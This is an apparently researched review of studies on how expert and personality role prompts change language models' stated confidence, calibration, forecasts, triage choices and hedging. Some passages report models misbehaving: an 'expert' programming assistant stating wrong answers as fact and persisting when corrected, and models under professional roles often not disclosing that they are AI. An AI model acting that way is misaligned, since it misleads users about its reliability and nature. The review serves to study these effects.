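Two limitations of the method affect the role experiment. It produces one estimate for every ten questions, so it can't show whether a model gives more confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. A set of about 100 questions also gives only about ten estimates, which makes the ECE of a single set unstable. On college physics, GPT-4o's ECE was 17% in the main test, 11% when the researchers shuffled the questions, and 27% when they asked five at a time. The average over all nine sets was steadier, at 13.2%,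 13.0% and 17.2% respectively.

The way a prompt asks for confidence can greatly change the confidence a model states. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 87% with the usual method and got 31% right. With AFCE it predicted 25% and got 36% right. (The reported ECE of 6% for AFCE must be a mistake, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 11 points here.) Since changing the format lowered GPT-4o's stated confidence by 62 percentage points, an experiment on roles has to keep the format the same.

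### Who is the expert?

Xu and colleagues then used AFCE with three roles: an expert in the subject, a layman, and a randomly chosen person. They adapted the design from experiments on people by the psychologist Don Moore and the economist Paul Healy. Their overplacement score is:

O = (C_role − A_role) − (C_self − A_self)

C_role is the share of questions that the model predicts the role will get right, and A_role is the model's accuracy when it answers in that role. C_self and A_self are the same quantities with no role. A positive overplacement score here means that the model rates the role too highly relative to itself, whereas in psychology overplacement usually means rating oneself too highly relative to others.

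All three models had positive scores for the expert and negative scores for the layman. For the randomly chosen person, Llama and GPT-4o had negative scores and Claude was close to balanced. Accuracy was about the same in every role. When A_role equals A_self, the score reduces to C_role − C_self, the difference between the model's prediction for the role and its prediction for itself.

The prompts in the paper's appendix affect how to interpret this difference. The answer prompt begins "You are a {role}". The confidence prompt instead introduces a third person with "A is an {role} in {subject}", then instructs the model to consider A's ability and estimate how many questions A can answer correctly. The main text describes the model as adopting the role and estimating its own confidence, but the confidence prompt never identifies the model as the expert.

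A model that expects an expert in chemistry to beat a layman at chemistry is right. The overplacement score can count this as an error because it compares the prediction for A with the model's own accuracy. GPT-4o predicted 51.1% for itself on expert chemistry and got 37.8%. People who have or are studying for a PhD in the subject score about 65% on GPQA as a whole. Suppose GPT-4o had predicted exactly 65% for A, and its accuracy in the expert role had stayed at 37.8%. Its score would be:

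O = (65 − 37.8) − (51.1 − 37.8) = 13.9 points

So a realistic prediction about a human expert would have counted as overplacement of almost 14 points. A prediction of 30% for the layman would have counted as underplacement of 21 points, though 30% is a reasonable guess at how an untrained person would score on four-option questions this hard.

Xu and colleagues chart confidence gaps and overplacement scores for the roles but give no ECE for any of them. Even if the model had been estimating its own performance rather than the expert's, the damage to calibration would have depended on the baseline. With AFCE and no role, GPT-4o was overconfident on all nine sets, by 2 to 21 points, so a rise in confidence would have worsened its calibration on every set. Llama and Claude were underconfident on college biology, so a modest rise would have improved their calibration there.

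### Imitating an expert and reporting one's own confidence

In another experiment in the same paper, Xu and colleagues did address the model as "you". They assigned each model a race, a gender and an age group, then asked how many questions "you can answer correctly". Llama and Claude became underconfident whichever demographic role they were given, while their accuracy barely changed. GPT-4o's estimates stayed much closer to its accuracy. This experiment is better evidence that a role can change a model's stated confidence without changing its accuracy, although none of the roles was an expert.

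The result also suggests that the models were predicting how a person in the assigned role would score, rather than estimating their own scores. Llama's estimate of its own physics score should not have dropped because it was told that it was a white man of 45, but a lower estimate makes sense as a prediction for an ordinary person. An expert role could raise estimates for the same reason, with the model giving the score it would predict for a chemist.

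A model given an expert role can say it is "95% confident" because an expert would say so, much as an actor playing a surgeon may say "I'm certain" because the character would. Readers can't tell from the number alone whether it describes the imagined expert or the model's chance of being right.

A user who puts "You are a world-class physicist" at the top of a prompt and asks for a confidence score wants to know how likely this particular answer is to be right. If the score is too high, the model is overconfident, however it arrived at the number. But the difference between predicting an expert's performance and rating its own answer does limit what the AFCE experiment can show. A model might predict nine out of ten for an expert called A and still give its own answer 60%, because the problem turned out to be difficult when the model worked through it.

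Some evidence suggests that models treat their own answers differently from other people's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares models' confidence in an answer presented as their own with their confidence in the same answer presented as the user's. Models rated all four options of each multiple-choice question, including those they would not have chosen, and were overconfident in answers presented as their own. A model's predictions about a third person are therefore a doubtful substitute for its confidence in itself.

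A better experiment could build on a method that Xiong and colleagues call self-probing. The model answers a question in one conversation and is asked in a separate one how likely that answer is to be correct. On GPT-4, this gave the most consistent improvement over the usual method. Researchers could add an expert role to the first conversation, the second, both or neither, and compare the confidence ratings. If confidence rose only when the role was in the second conversation, the role would be affecting the rating. If it rose when the role was only in the first, the answers written in the role would be more convincing, or better. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published.

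### Telling a model to be confident or cautious

Xiong and colleagues ran one of the earliest tests of giving the model itself a role. They began a prompt to the June 2023 version of ChatGPT with either "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT". The prompt then asked for step-by-step reasoning, an answer and a confidence score.

The two roles produced almost the same distribution of confidence scores. ECE was 0.274 with the confident role and 0.281 with the cautious one, so the cautious role did not improve calibration. Discrimination was slightly better with the cautious role, at an AUROC of 0.595 compared with 0.568, but both figures are close to chance.

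The model had little room to become more confident. In the confident role, its accuracy was 71% and its ECE was 27 points, which implies an average confidence of about 98% if it was overconfident at every level. That could explain why the confident role had so little effect, but not why the cautious role didn't lower the scores. This model apparently stated high confidence whichever temperament it was assigned.

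The experiment had no version without a role, so it could not have detected a change in confidence that both roles caused. It also tested how the model was told to speak, not how competent it was told to be. A model might respond to "expert", which implies that the person is usually right, even if it doesn't respond to "confident". The result is still a reason not to assume that a model's stated confidence follows the most obvious meaning of its role.

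### Personality roles

Longer descriptions of temperament had clearer effects in a later study that included a no-personality baseline. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3, two sizes of Llama 3 (8B and 70B), GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini judge how relevant a passage was to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. After each judgment, they repeated the personality description and asked the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100. They used three collections with a total of 15,523 passages that people had already rated.

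The ten roles were high and low versions of the "Big Five" personality traits that psychologists use: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The low-conscientiousness role, for example, described someone who dislikes schedules and leaves tasks until the last minute. Each description ran to several sentences, much longer than "You are a cautious GPT".

Chen and colleagues scored confidence separately for right and wrong judgments. Let c⁺ now stand for the average confidence in right judgments and c⁻ for the average confidence in wrong ones. The two scores and their harmonic mean are:

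R_U = c⁺

R_O = 1 − c⁻

HMR = 2 · R_O · R_U / (R_O + R_U)

The low-conscientiousness role reduced confidence in wrong judgments and improved the combined score, HMR, in all 24 combinations of model, prompt and collection. The high-neuroticism role, described as anxious and self-critical, did the same for every model except DeepSeek-V3. Both roles also reduced confidence in correct judgments. The high-conscientiousness role had the opposite effect, producing the highest confidence in correct judgments for GPT-4o and both Llama models, but the models were also too confident when they were wrong.

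High conscientiousness is the closest of these roles to an expert. Its description emphasises "meticulous attention to detail", reliability and responsibility, which would fit an expert auditor or physician. GPT-4o agreed slightly more with human raters in this role. On one collection, its Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) rose from 0.306 to 0.325. Some of its extra confidence may therefore have been justified.

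The high-extraversion role is a useful comparison because its description includes the instruction to speak "with enthusiasm and confidence". Only Llama-3-70B became clearly more overconfident in this role. As in the test by Xiong and colleagues, explicitly mentioning confidence had less effect than one might expect.

The claim that low conscientiousness improves calibration needs more caution, because HMR does not measure calibration. Suppose a model answers 85% of questions correctly, and its confidence averages 90% on correct answers and 85% on wrong ones. Its overall confidence is about 89%, four points above its accuracy, but its HMR is only 0.26. If a role lowers every confidence score by 30 points, HMR doubles to 0.51, even though average confidence falls to about 59%, 26 points below accuracy, and the model separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

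This happens because R_O + R_U equals 1 + c⁺ − c⁻, which stays constant when every confidence score falls by the same amount. With that sum fixed, HMR, the harmonic mean of R_O and R_U, is highest when the midpoint of c⁺ and c⁻ is 50%, whatever the model's accuracy. The models' agreement with human raters was modest, so lower confidence may well have been appropriate in this task. But the results establish only that personality roles changed stated confidence. Showing that they improved calibration would require an ECE or Brier score.

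One of the two task prompts also began by calling the model "an expert in evaluating the relevance of text passages to user queries", so with that prompt even the baseline with no personality had an expert role. The other prompt did not call the model an expert, but it also gave different instructions for reasoning, so comparing the two would not isolate the role's effect.

### Expert roles in medical studies

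Medical researchers have included expert roles, often called "expert mimicry", in tests of confidence. In *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Techniques for Accuracy and Confidence Elicitation in Medical LLMs*, Naderi, Atf and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and two Llama models on Persian-language questions from Iranian medical board examinations. They used 156 configurations, which differed in prompt style, the randomness of the model's replies and the confidence scale (1 to 10 or 1 to 100). They scored the results by ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

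Naderi and colleagues tested expert mimicry among other prompt styles, but their abstract gives no ECE, Brier score or AUROC for it and describes no effect specific to it. Their main findings concern other styles. Prompts for step-by-step reasoning made answers more accurate but also led to overconfidence, and emotional appeals inflated confidence further. The study shows that prompt style can change confidence scores on medical questions, but it is not evidence that expert roles do.

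A study may also adopt an expert role while choosing its prompt, before it measures confidence. *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (2025) used 60 examination questions and GPT-3.5 to choose the prompt and settings for all the models in the study. The researchers kept the most accurate combination and found expert mimicry among the helpful techniques. Because they chose the prompt for accuracy, the selection doesn't show how each technique affected confidence. Results from a model tested only with the chosen prompt can't show this either, because there is no baseline for comparison.

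*A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities* (Jeon and Lee, 2025) reports the confidence models stated under an expert role. Jeon and Lee had two related models, the general Gemma 3 and the medically trained MedGemma, check published clinical trials against CONSORT, a checklist of what a trial report should contain. The models had to find the sentences that satisfied each item and state their confidence. One prompt gave the model the role of an expert auditor, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a third provided worked examples.

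According to the abstract, overconfidence was pronounced "especially under clinical role-playing conditions". The average confidence scores show this less clearly. MedGemma's confidence was lower as an auditor (74.8%) than with the step-by-step prompt (80.9%), while Gemma's was almost the same (91% and 90.0%). With worked examples, MedGemma's confidence rose to 94.1% and Gemma's fell to 70.0%.

The calibration errors in this study are also hard to interpret, because Jeon and Lee compared confidence with an F1 score, which isn't the probability that an answer is right. The F1 score measures how closely the sentences a model picked matched those chosen by human experts. The criterion was so strict that the average score was 0.062 for Gemma and 0.089 for MedGemma. Subtracting these from the average confidence of about 83% gives 0.78 and 0.74, the same as the published ECEs. With F1 scores this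 low, the ECEs mostly reflect how high the models' confidence was.

By that measure, MedGemma's lower confidence as an auditor should have reduced its error, since Jeon and Lee found no substantial differences in F1 between prompts. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that role-playing made overconfidence worse. A more relevant finding is that the correlation between confidence and performance almost disappeared in the auditor role, which would be a loss of discrimination. However, the role may not have been the cause, because the auditor prompt also required explicit justification for each judgment and the study had no plain prompt for comparison.

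### Newer models

The closest test on more recent models is in *Label Over Logic?* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged comments with and without logical fallacies and rated their confidence. The study mainly tested whether labels showing who had written a comment would sway the judgments. As a check, the researchers repeated the test with a direct prompt, a step-by-step prompt and an expert prompt.

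GPT-5.2 was slightly less confident with the expert prompt than with the direct one. For comments without a fallacy that were labelled as coming from an AI, its average confidence rating fell from 4.42 to 4.19. Gemini's confidence was high throughout and changed little. Claude's ratings were often highest with the step-by-step prompt. For comments with a fallacy and an AI label, Claude averaged 4.29 with the direct prompt, 4.71 with the step-by-step prompt and 4.35 with the expert prompt.

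These differences are small and not all in the same direction, which is evidence against a general rule that an expert role makes models state higher confidence. They come from one kind of judgment, and we can't tell from average ratings whether confidence matched accuracy. Gemini's ratings, like those of ChatGPT in 2023, may also have been too high to rise much further.

No published experiment appears to have compared the calibration of stated confidence with and without an expert role in models released in 2026. Ji and colleagues tested roles on models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but did not measure stated confidence.

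## What does an expert role do to probabilities in forecasting and clinical triage?

In the experiments described so far, a model usually answered a question and then rated its confidence in that answer. In forecasting, the probability is the answer, and it is scored against what happens. Because the question is about the event, there is less doubt about whether the number describes the model or an imagined expert. In the main forecasting experiment, an expert role made models' probabilities more extreme, with little or no measurable gain in accuracy. In clinical triage, where researchers measured confidence from token probabilities, emergency roles improved calibration on emergency patients and worsened it on routine ones.

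### A superforecaster role

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who popularized the term, co-authored *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which compared 38 prompts. A plain control prompt, which serves as the no-role baseline, asked for a probability between 0% and 100%. The other 37 each changed it in some way, for example by asking for step-by-step reasoning or offering a tip.

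Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B) forecast the answers to the same 100 yes-or-no questions under every prompt. The answers became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The questions included whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of the year and whether a French weather station would be warmer on 15 December than on 8 December.

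The expert role was "You are a highly accurate superforecaster, known for making well-calibrated predictions." With this role, forecasts averaged 17.1 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13.4 points for the control. Only four of the 38 prompts had a larger effect on this distance. The average forecast was 45.3% in both cases, so the role made forecasts more extreme in both directions. But in the study's main analysis, the role changed the Brier score by only −0.001, with a p-value of 0.997 after correction for the number of prompts.

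Warning the models about overconfidence had much less effect than giving them the role. With the warning, their forecasts were 13.7 points from 50%, almost the same as with the control. Models that rated their own answers also responded weakly to prompts that mentioned confidence directly.

### How much should bolder forecasts have gained?

Bolder forecasts should score better if the extra boldness is justified. The published averages are enough to estimate by how much, though the paper does not make this calculation. If a forecaster is calibrated, an event given probability p happens with probability p, so the expected squared error is:

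p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p) = 0.25 − (p − 0.5)²

For a set of forecasts with mean m and standard deviation s, the expected Brier score is therefore:

0.25 − [s² + (m − 0.5)²]

The control forecasts had a mean of 0.453 and a standard deviation of 0.185. The superforecaster role left the mean unchanged and raised the standard deviation to 0.217. If both sets of forecasts had been calibrated, the expected score would have been 0.214 for the control and 0.201 with the role, an improvement of 0.013.

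The table compares this prediction with the actual results for the role and three other prompts. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Prompt | Average distance from 50% (points) | Predicted change in Brier score if calibrated | Actual change, simple average | Estimate in the main analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster role | 17.1 | −0.013 | −0.006 | −0.001 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 17.2 | −0.017 | −0.016 | −0.011 |
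| "Take a deep breath" | 14.6 | −0.002 | −0.009 | −0.005 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 | −0.027 | +0.025 | +0.030 |

Prompting for step-by-step reasoning made the forecasts about as bold as the expert role did, but improved the score by 0.010 more. If both sets of forecasts were calibrated, the forecasts themselves would account for only 0.004 of that difference. The Bayesian prompt told models to start from a prior probability and update it with each piece of evidence. It produced the boldest forecasts of all and made them significantly less accurate, so added boldness can reduce accuracy.

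The last two columns differ because Schoenegger and colleagues analysed the results in two ways. They describe both sets of figures as differences from the control, but the main analysis may have compared each prompt with the average prompt instead. That would explain why nearly all its estimates are about 0.005 higher than the simple averages, and why its estimates add up to almost zero. The paper's second study has the same pattern. The simple average is therefore probably the better measure of the role's effect, and by that measure a little under half of the predicted gain appeared.

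Neither figure is precise. Based on the standard deviation of the individual changes in score, the 95% interval for the simple average runs from an improvement of 0.017 to a loss of 0.005, which includes both no gain and the full gain of 0.013. The true uncertainty is larger, because four models forecasting the same event don't provide four independent tests. Each model also gave only one forecast per question under each prompt, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that the scores of single forecasts varied considerably between runs, even when averaged over 1,610 questions.

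The role prompt also differed from the control in its wording. The control began "Please answer the following question with a probabilistic estimate", while the role prompt continued "Then provide a probabilistic estimate", which may have encouraged the models to reason before giving a number. The deep-breath prompt had the same "Then provide" wording but no role. Its forecasts were 14.6 points away from 50%, so the wording might explain about a third of the increase in boldness. The role prompt's forecasts were still bolder than these and scored slightly worse.

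### Was the control underconfident?

The averages can't show whether the shift toward more extreme probabilities made calibration better or worse. If the models were underconfident in the control condition, the expert role might have made them equally overconfident, which would leave the score unchanged. The role might instead have improved their reasoning slightly, which would justify part of the shift, while the rest was overconfidence that cancelled the gain.

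The control's Brier score would help to distinguish these cases, but the paper doesn't give it. It can be estimated at about 0.22 from each model's average score and the simple averages for the 37 other prompts. A calibrated forecaster with the same spread of forecasts would expect 0.214. The difference suggests that the control was already slightly overconfident, in which case bolder forecasts would improve the score only if they were based on better information. But with only 100 questions, the standard error of an average Brier score is about 0.016, more than twice the difference.

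Pooling the four models could also hide opposite effects. The expert role might have helped an underconfident model and harmed an overconfident one, or helped with political questions and harmed forecasts of share prices. Researchers would need to measure calibration separately for each model and prompt to detect such differences.

### A longer role and newer models

In their second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested a much longer superforecaster role on the same 100 questions, using the original four models and two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. The prompt explained the Brier score, told the model to start from the frequency of similar past events, and listed principles of good forecasting. In the main analysis, the role's effect was −0.002, with an adjusted p-value of 0.985. The simple average effect was −0.010, which was also not significant after correction.

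Three other prompts in the second study referred to expert forecasters. One called the model "an expert superforecaster", another called it "an expert forecaster", and the third told it to think like one. None significantly changed accuracy. The paper does not report how bold the forecasts were under each prompt in this study, so it is unclear whether the longer roles produced the same pattern as the short one.

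Even a significant gain from the long role would have been hard to attribute to the claim of expertise. In the first study, two prompts that asked about the frequency of similar events, with no role, improved the simple average by 0.016 and 0.019. Both gains remained significant after correction, although not in the main analysis. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) also combined a role with instructions, for an assistant that helped people make forecasts. Its prompt called the model "a seasoned superforecaster" and told it how to find comparable past events and weigh the arguments on each side.

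Forecasting evaluations often give every model an expert role, which makes the role's effect impossible to measure. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, told twelve models that they were superforecasters and gave them news summaries for questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The models were typically overconfident, especially about events they thought likely. GPT-4.1 was close to calibrated for forecasts below about 70%, but its accuracy dropped sharply above that. These models may have been just as overconfident without the role.

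Lu also tried a more extreme expert role. The language models had to write a short film script, set after the event, in which Tetlock and the forecaster Nate Silver discussed what had happened and what their statistical models had predicted. Lu told the language models that those predictions were never wrong. Eleven of the twelve language models had worse Brier scores with this prompt than with the superforecaster role, and the score of the best one, o3, rose from 0.135 to 0.199.

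The two Claude models became very underconfident, giving about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time, although a claim of infallibility might be expected to produce overconfidence. The worse scores can't be attributed to the fictional experts alone, because the script format changed several things at once, including adding a 150-word limit that left little room for reasoning.

Tests of newer models also lack a baseline without the role. In a tournament from January to April 2026, Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own, using models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all with a prompt that began "You are a professional forecaster interviewing for a job". Because the prompt was constant, the tournament could rank the models but not measure the effect of the role. By then, the difference in score between a team of the leading bots and a team of professional forecasters was not statistically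 significant. Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, has also run an automated search for better forecasting prompts, but its control prompt already contained the same role.

### Thousands of economists

One large experiment did include a no-role baseline, though it collected single numbers instead of probabilities. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) used GPT-4o to imitate the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters over 50 quarterly rounds. They gave the model descriptions of 2,368 different economics experts and, for each description, asked it to forecast euro-area inflation, growth and unemployment. They also had it make 100 forecasts per round without any description.

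The roles made no significant difference to forecast error, with an average gap of 0.01 percentage points between forecasts with and without a role (p = 0.31). Iadisernia and Camassa note that an earlier study of the American equivalent of this survey found forecasts were less accurate without detailed descriptions of the forecasters. However, that study replaced the descriptions with a generic forecaster prompt, so it compared two kinds of role.

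The 2,368 simulated experts also agreed with one another almost completely. The typical standard deviation of their forecasts for the following year's inflation was 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.24 among the human forecasters. The average error of the simulated panel's median forecast was 0.95 points up to 2023, so an analyst who took the panel's agreement as a sign of certainty would have been badly overconfident. The human panel, with an average error of 1.00 point, would also have misled such an analyst, though less so because its members disagreed more.

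The effect may depend on the role. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) reports that models forecast the labour market more accurately in practical roles, such as human resources manager, than in abstract ones. In the policy researcher role, they tended to overestimate uncertainty. An expert title doesn't necessarily make a model more confident, since the work people associate with the title may matter more.

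### Emergency roles in clinical triage

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested expert roles on this task with five medical models (MedGemma-27B and four versions of HuatuoGPT-o1). Each model chose whether the patient should stay at home, seek routine care, or seek emergency care.

The cases came from two sources. The larger set described 1,466 patients in an American emergency department with a suspected stroke or transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke. The smaller set had 201 less urgent cases of the kind a family doctor might see.

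Each expert role was a single sentence in the system prompt that called the model an emergency department physician or nurse. The researchers compared these roles with "a helpful assistant" and with no role, and kept the rest of the prompt the same, which makes the comparison cleaner than most in the research on stated confidence. They measured calibration with the ECE, calculated from the token probabilities of the three answer letters.

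On the emergency cases, the two roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points and reduced ECE by about the same amount. On the routine cases, they often lowered accuracy by about 10 points and made calibration worse. The effects varied in size between models, and not all were statistically significant.

### Does the role only make "emergency" more likely?

Abdullahi and colleagues describe the roles as "behavioral priors" that suit some settings better than others. A more specific explanation is that an emergency role mainly makes a model choose "emergency" more often. That would help when most patients need emergency care and do harm when few do, even if the model became no better at telling which patients need it.

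A shift toward "emergency" answers could produce accuracy changes of the observed size. Suppose a role changes 20 of every 100 answers from "routine care" to "emergency". If all 100 patients need emergency care, accuracy rises by 20 points. If none do, and half of the 20 changed answers were originally right, accuracy falls by 10 points. The share of "emergency" answers did rise under the medical roles, by up to 21 percentage points in the smallest HuatuoGPT model, which is close to the largest gain in accuracy.

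The changes in calibration could result from the changes in accuracy. If a role doesn't change an overconfident model's confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy narrows on emergency cases, where accuracy rises, and widens on routine cases, where it falls. A model that always answered "emergency" with complete confidence would be perfectly calibrated on a set of patients who were all emergencies, even though it used no information about them.

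Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, offers a way to test this explanation. It separates sensitivity, the ability to tell two kinds of case apart, from the criterion, the amount of evidence someone needs before giving a particular answer. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) uses the theory to measure language models' performance, without assuming that they work like human observers.

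The test needs both the hit rate, which is the share of true emergencies that the model calls emergencies, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of other cases that it calls emergencies. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026), which studies a different task, explains that a rise in both rates suggests a change of criterion, while more false alarms and fewer hits suggest a loss of sensitivity. If the emergency roles made a model better at recognising emergencies, its hit rate could rise without more false alarms.

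Abdullahi and colleagues' results look more like a change of criterion. Accuracy rose on the emergency cases, where extra "emergency" answers are likely to be correct, and fell on the routine cases, where they are likely to be false alarms. The medical roles also raised the ratio of over-triage (too much urgency) to under-triage (too little). But the paper does not report the two rates separately or say how many cases in each set truly needed emergency care, so the published figures aren't enough to complete the test.

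Other research makes a change of criterion plausible. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied how models judge whether a text was written by AI. Prompts designed to bias the answers mainly changed the criterion and left sensitivity about the same. When a prompt stated what share of the texts came from AI, five of six post-trained models shifted their judgments 1.3 to 3.9 times as much as the benchmark for that information. An emergency department role might similarly shift judgments by implying that most patients are seriously ill.

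The simple explanation does not fit the HuatuoGPT-72B results so well. Under the physician role, the model's over-triage ratio was only 0.01, or about one case of over-triage for every hundred of under-triage. If the ratio covers both sets of patients, the model sent fewer than ten people to emergency care unnecessarily, so over-triage can't explain any large loss on the routine cases.

Some of the smaller models also became less consistent on routine cases. With a role, the letter they wrote matched the letter with the highest token probability about 20 points less often than without one. A greater preference for "emergency" would not by itself cause this mismatch. The mismatch also makes the ECE less informative about these models, because the token probabilities no longer described the answers that users would read.

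### What the role reveals about the patient

An emergency role also gives the model accurate information about the larger set of cases, since those patients were in an emergency department. The prompt with no role left this out. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from knowing the setting, much as a role that includes the words "elastic collisions" identifies the physics needed for a question.

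Researchers could test this by telling the model where the patient is without assigning it a role, and by adding a family doctor role. If the family doctor role improved results on routine cases and worsened them on emergencies, that would be strong evidence that each role mainly shifts answers towards the cases its profession usually sees. Abdullahi and colleagues tested only emergency roles and list this as a limitation.

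The mix of patients determines whether an emergency role helps overall. If the role raises accuracy by 20 points on emergencies and lowers it by 10 on routine cases, it breaks even when one patient in three is an emergency. On a telephone advice line where one caller in ten has an emergency, it would lower accuracy by 7 points. These figures use the larger effects in the study and count all errors equally. But sending a stroke patient home is far more dangerous than sending someone with a cold to hospital, so a service might reasonably accept lower accuracy to avoid under-triage.

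Language models can be too quick to recommend urgent care even without an emergency role. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on notes from telephone triage. When asked directly for a decision, models recommended too much care in up to 44% of cases, and the basic version had an accuracy of 0.47. When the model had to select a nurses' guideline and work through its questions, accuracy reached 0.95 and over-triage fell to 2% or less on the subset where the researchers compared it. The guideline supplied the criterion, so the result did not depend on how urgent the model assumed most calls to be.

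### Bold and cautious physicians

Abdullahi and colleagues also tested bold and cautious versions of the emergency physician role. Three of the five models sent slightly more patients to emergency care under both versions than under the plain physician role, by up to 4 percentage points. Going by the ordinary meanings of the words, the cautious version should send more patients and the bold version fewer.

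The effects of the cautious and bold physician roles also differed between models. HuatuoGPT-72B chose "emergency" in 72% of cases as a cautious physician and 69% as a bold one, while MedGemma chose it in 85% as a cautious physician and 87% as a bold one. The cautious role raised HuatuoGPT-72B's ratio of over-triage to under-triage from 0.01 to 0.14, but MedGemma's ratio was higher in the bold role (0.73) than in the cautious one (0.53).

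"Cautious" is ambiguous in triage. It could mean avoiding missed emergencies, which leads to more urgent advice, or avoiding false alarms, which leads to less urgent advice. But this ambiguity can't fully explain why both adjectives pushed some models in the same direction. The paper reports no separate calibration figures for these versions, so it shows only that the adjectives did not reliably control how urgently the models responded.

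Doctors may find it hard to tell from a model's explanation whether the role has helped. Three clinicians on the research team compared explanations written with and without a medical role, in cases where three language models had all preferred the same explanation. The clinicians reported low confidence in 95.9% of their judgments about the quality of the reasoning.

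## Does an expert role change hedging and admissions of limits?

Besides changing the probabilities a model gives, an expert role could make its wording more or less tentative, lead it to add precise but unsupported details, or stop it from admitting that it is an AI with limits. Researchers have to measure these effects separately because a model can hedge a diagnosis, cite a study that doesn't exist and claim a medical degree in the same reply. The evidence on hedging is thin, and the evidence on unsupported details is mixed. The effect is clearest on whether models disclose that they are AI. In one large audit, models that otherwise almost always made this clear did so in just over a third of their replies under professional roles.

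### Bold experts and cautious experts

*A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona* (Ross, Muller and colleagues, 2023) is an early report of an "expert" assistant sounding too confident. It describes a programming assistant that IBM researchers built on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Their first prompt introduced "Socrates, an expert automatic AI software engineering assistant". In informal tests, Socrates stated wrong answers as facts and sometimes stuck to them when the user objected. It also sometimes replied "I don't know" to questions it could answer.

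Ross and colleagues then described Socrates as "humble" and rewrote the sample answers in the prompt to begin with phrases like "I think you would do something like this". They report that the assistant became less overconfident and easier to correct. Their final prompt also dropped the word "expert". Because they made several changes and didn't count the results, we can't tell whether "expert" caused the overconfidence or which change reduced it.

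The new sample answers also show how hedging can increase without improving calibration. One of them puts "I believe" before the definition of a palindrome, which is not in doubt. If a model copies this and writes "I believe" before everything, the phrase no longer helps a reader spot the answers that are likely to be wrong.

A more recent study, *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), came to nearly the opposite conclusion about experts. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions on medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. It answered each question with no role, with a plain role such as "You are an expert economist", and with a more elaborate role that the researchers' software picked from a collection of 38. The software picked either the role prompt most similar to the question or one that another model chose from a shortlist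 of similar prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities, without being shown which prompt had produced them.

| Prompt | Expertise depth | Clarity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 |
| Plain expert role | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 |
| Elaborate role, picked by similarity | 3.90 | 4.51 | 4.78 |
| Elaborate role, picked from a shortlist | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 |

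All the roles made the answers deeper but less clear, while accuracy scores hardly changed. Xiao and colleagues also conclude that expert roles encourage "more cautious language", which they think helps when people want advice. On questions asking for advice, answers with a role from the shortlist scored slightly higher overall than answers with no role (4.40 compared with 4.38). On questions asking for an explanation, the answers with a role scored lower (4.32 compared with 4.44).

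However, the researchers did not count cautious expressions. They based their conclusion about caution on reading the answers and on the safety scores, and safe advice doesn't have to be tentative. For example, one question describes chest pain that has lasted three days and gets worse on the stairs. "Go to hospital now" would be a safe answer without a hedge.

Safety scores rose only with the elaborate roles, which Xiao and colleagues wrote to encourage each profession's usual way of communicating. They fell slightly with the plain expert role. Any extra caution may therefore come from the description of how a doctor or counsellor talks rather than from the claim of expertise. The elaborate roles also produced much longer answers, which could contain more hedges without having more hedges per word.

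The conclusion is still plausible, because many professionals choose their words carefully when they advise the public. A model imitating a physician talking to a patient might add caveats, whereas the superforecaster role in the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues led to more extreme probabilities. The effect of a role on hedging may therefore depend on the profession, and an average over many professions could hide it.

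### Counting hedges and disclaimers

Nobody appears to have published a count of a model's hedges on the same questions with and without an expert role, though counting hedges is not difficult. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) gave models roles, used a program to search their written reasoning for expressions such as "might", "could be" and "I think", and adjusted the counts for length.

Any reduction in hedging might be small, because models don't hedge much to begin with. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compares people and language models trying to persuade quiz-takers. The people used hedging terms about 40% more often than the models.

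*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted disclaimers but varied the user's role, not the model's. The study collected 35,055 answers about mental health care from 41 models, using the same cases written from the point of view of a patient, a caregiver and a clinician. When a patient or caregiver asked, 95% of the answers recommended seeing a professional, and 14% included a disclaimer such as "I'm not a doctor". When a clinician asked, 66% recommended seeing a professional, and 6% included a disclaimer.

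*Who's Asking?* (2025) found a similar pattern in refusals. Models refused 15% of questions from patients, 9% from caregivers and 5% from practitioners, compared with 8% of questions that gave no role.

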